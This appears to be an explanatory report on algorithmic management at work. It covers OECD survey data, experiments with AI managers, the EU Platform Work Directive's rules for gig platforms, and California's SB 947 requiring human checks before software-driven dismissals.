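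Delivery and ride-hailing apps go furthest in using software to manage workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and the practice has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. An app that assigns someone's work, sets the price and can close their account is closer to being a boss than the program in Quinnipiac's question.

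### How common it is

The broadest figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the results in February 2025. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 tools. The list begins with allocating work schedules and allocating work activities, the two functions in Quinnipiac's question. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind, from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

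| Place | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures count any firm that has at least one such tool, even a program that only records working hours, so they don't show that 90% of Americans are managed by software. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition. Most of the tools probably aren't AI, since only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI in late 2026, though larger ones use it more.

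A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect their employees' working lives. The OECD's 79% is higher largely because it also counts workplaces where software helps to manage people but doesn't make decisions.

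The American answers are also oddly uniform. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. Large software packages often bundle many functions, so an American firm may get a dozen tools in one purchase. But some managers may have ticked every box, or counted functions their firm owns and never uses. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations. That figure is high enough that it should be checked against workers' own reports.

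These firms still have human managers. Of those surveyed, 60% said the tools had increased the need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and 32% said the same of social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts. Software seems to be taking over parts of the supervisor's job without replacing the supervisor, which is a milder change than the one the poll asked about.

### Experiments with automated managers

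People who dislike the idea of an AI boss don't necessarily work worse for one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which some participants worked under AI management and others under human management. The two groups didn't differ significantly in performance, motivation, commitment to future work, or how fair they thought the management was. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

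The experiment is a favourable test for AI. People on Mechanical Turk are used to taking instructions from a website and rarely meet whoever is paying them, so a human manager may have added little. Online tasks also involve none of the problems a supervisor handles over months, such as clashing shifts, quarrels between colleagues or requests for promotion. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

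In other experiments, people managed by algorithms reported lower status and more negative emotions. The same review describes five such studies, whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. In some of them, participants took live instructions and feedback from a manager built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Newer models are far better at conversation, which might reduce the irritation. But if people feel lower in status because their employer hasn't given them a human manager, a more fluent program wouldn't help.

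The two sets of results are compatible. Someone can feel slighted and still finish a task, particularly if it is short and paid. In a permanent job, the same feeling might eventually lead them to work less hard or resign. Research on delivery apps and ordinary workplaces, most of it from before generative AI, has linked algorithmic management to heavier workloads, job insecurity, less autonomy and lower job satisfaction. That evidence covers real jobs over longer periods, but it is harder to interpret because a company that buys software to speed up its staff might have put them under pressure anyway.

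*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) compares human managers with two AI managers that the researchers built. Participants could see an avatar of their manager during the task, and the manager's evaluation of their work affected their pay. One AI manager, trained on evaluation principles that people had defined, marked the work more harshly than the human managers did, and its workers earned 40% less.

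People's motivation nevertheless held up. It depended on how fairly they felt they were treated, under both human and AI managers. Under a human manager, people felt less fairly treated the further their evaluation fell below their own opinion of their work. This effect was weaker under the AI, perhaps because participants saw its low marks as measurements, whereas they felt slighted by low marks from a person.

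An employer could read this as evidence that AI management works and saves money. But it also means workers may be slower to notice when a program underpays them, which is a reason for somebody else to check. The result also seems to depend on the system's design, since another AI system in the study lowered people's sense of fairness, and their motivation fell too. A company can make its software as strict or as generous as it likes, so the 40% isn't a general feature of AI bosses.

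### Where people accept software

Americans object less to AI that works alongside a person than to AI that replaces one. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14% wanted to rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Many of the people who turned down an AI supervisor might therefore accept one that drew up a schedule a human manager could change, though Quinnipiac didn't offer that option.

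People also seem to mind software more when it judges them personally than when it only decides which call they take next. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, where software scores how much empathy she shows. She has a hoarse voice and has struggled with the scoring.

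Employers' own choices follow a similar pattern. Across the six countries in the OECD's survey, 23% of managers said that their firms used software to reward good performance, and 14% that they used it to punish poor performance. European firms were also less likely to track location, health or conversations than working hours. Firms may be respecting their workers' feelings here, or simply the law, which is stricter about personal data in Europe. But managers at firms without any tools did name staff resistance as the second most common reason in every country except the United States, where it was a lack of skills. (The most common reason everywhere was cost.)

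None of this shows how many people would turn down a job with an AI supervisor. The experiments measured what people did once they had an automated manager, while pollsters asked whether people would take such a job in the first place. Millions of people work through apps, so plenty will accept an automated manager when the hours suit them or they have few alternatives, but that doesn't show that the other 80% in the poll would. To find out, an employer could advertise the same job with a human or an AI supervisor, vary the pay at random and count the applicants. If an extra dollar an hour were enough to even out the numbers, the reluctance in the poll would be real, but employers could overcome it at little cost.

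### Europe's rules for platforms

The most detailed rules on algorithmic management are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It does not cover a hotel that uses software to direct its own housekeepers. Airbnb, which news reports often list as a platform, also seems to be exempt, because the directive excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets.

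When a courier signs up with a delivery app, the company must explain by the first working day which automated systems it uses, what kinds of decisions they make, and which factors count most. The systems may not process data about the courier's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the courier is off duty, or be used to predict whether the courier will join a union.

A human must make any decision to suspend the courier or close the account, and the company must give its reasons in writing. The courier can also ask for an explanation of any automated decision, discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it, and request a review. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024).

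These protections apply to self-employed couriers as well as employees. The directive also makes it easier to prove that someone is an employee, with rights such as sick pay. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that they are employed, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Courts should consider the use of automated management as one of those facts.

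Most couriers can't use these rights yet. A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments intend to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

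On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries that don't comply risk fines. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, and Europeans are now also debating whether to ban some kinds of data collection at work.

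### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected that the bill required notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it went too far in restricting the use of customer ratings, which can help employers reward good staff.

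The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a narrower version, SB 947, in 2026. It dropped the restriction on customer ratings and the duty to warn workers before using a system. The Assembly passed it by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. Suppose a warehouse's software marks a worker as too slow and recommends dismissal. If the employer relies mainly on the software, a person must first corroborate the recommendation, for example by looking at the worker's output, personnel file or supervisor evaluations. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it. If the worker is still dismissed, the employer must give them written notice that the decision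 relied mainly on software, and the worker can ask for a description of the data behind it.

The check may be weak. The law lets the reviewer corroborate a recommendation with the same data that the software used. In the van camera case, a reviewer would have confirmed the mistake by looking only at the recorded scores, but would have caught it by watching the video. An earlier draft, which the Assembly committee analysed in June, required an independent investigation. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is little for a large company. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. But once they show that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't mainly rely on the software.

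The June draft also covered independent contractors, but the final law refers to employees. That probably leaves out most ride-hailing drivers, even though software manages them more completely than almost any other workers. Uber and Lyft were among the companies that opposed the bill. California has therefore protected the staff of ordinary employers, while the European Union has protected a nearly opposite group, people who work through apps.

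Employers' groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would regulate even low-risk software, raise costs, expose small firms to expensive lawsuits over minor errors, and discourage tools that can reduce bias. They were objecting to the June draft, and the later changes met some of their concerns. The OECD's survey partly supports their point about bias. American managers commonly thought the tools made decisions less biased, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. Sixty percent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, though people don't always judge their own decisions well.

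Unions and privacy groups argued that constant pressure from software causes exhaustion and injuries. They said algorithmic speed quotas at Amazon warehouses led workers to skip bathroom breaks and ignore safety measures. They also cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input, which would be 12% of all managers. A poll by a résumé website is weak evidence for that figure, but even a much smaller share would mean that software was already making important decisions about many workers on its own.

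Managers share some of the unions' worries. Nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools told the OECD they had seen at least one problem with them. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable when the software made a wrong decision. Almost as many couldn't follow its logic or thought it didn't protect workers' health well enough.

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had asked him to sign, Johnson reports, and the two he vetoed concerned health care. Merchant (2026) writes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that one of the new laws bans using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. But SB 947 requires a human check only for discipline and dismissal. A program could still assign tasks and set schedules, as Quinnipiac's question described, without a human check.
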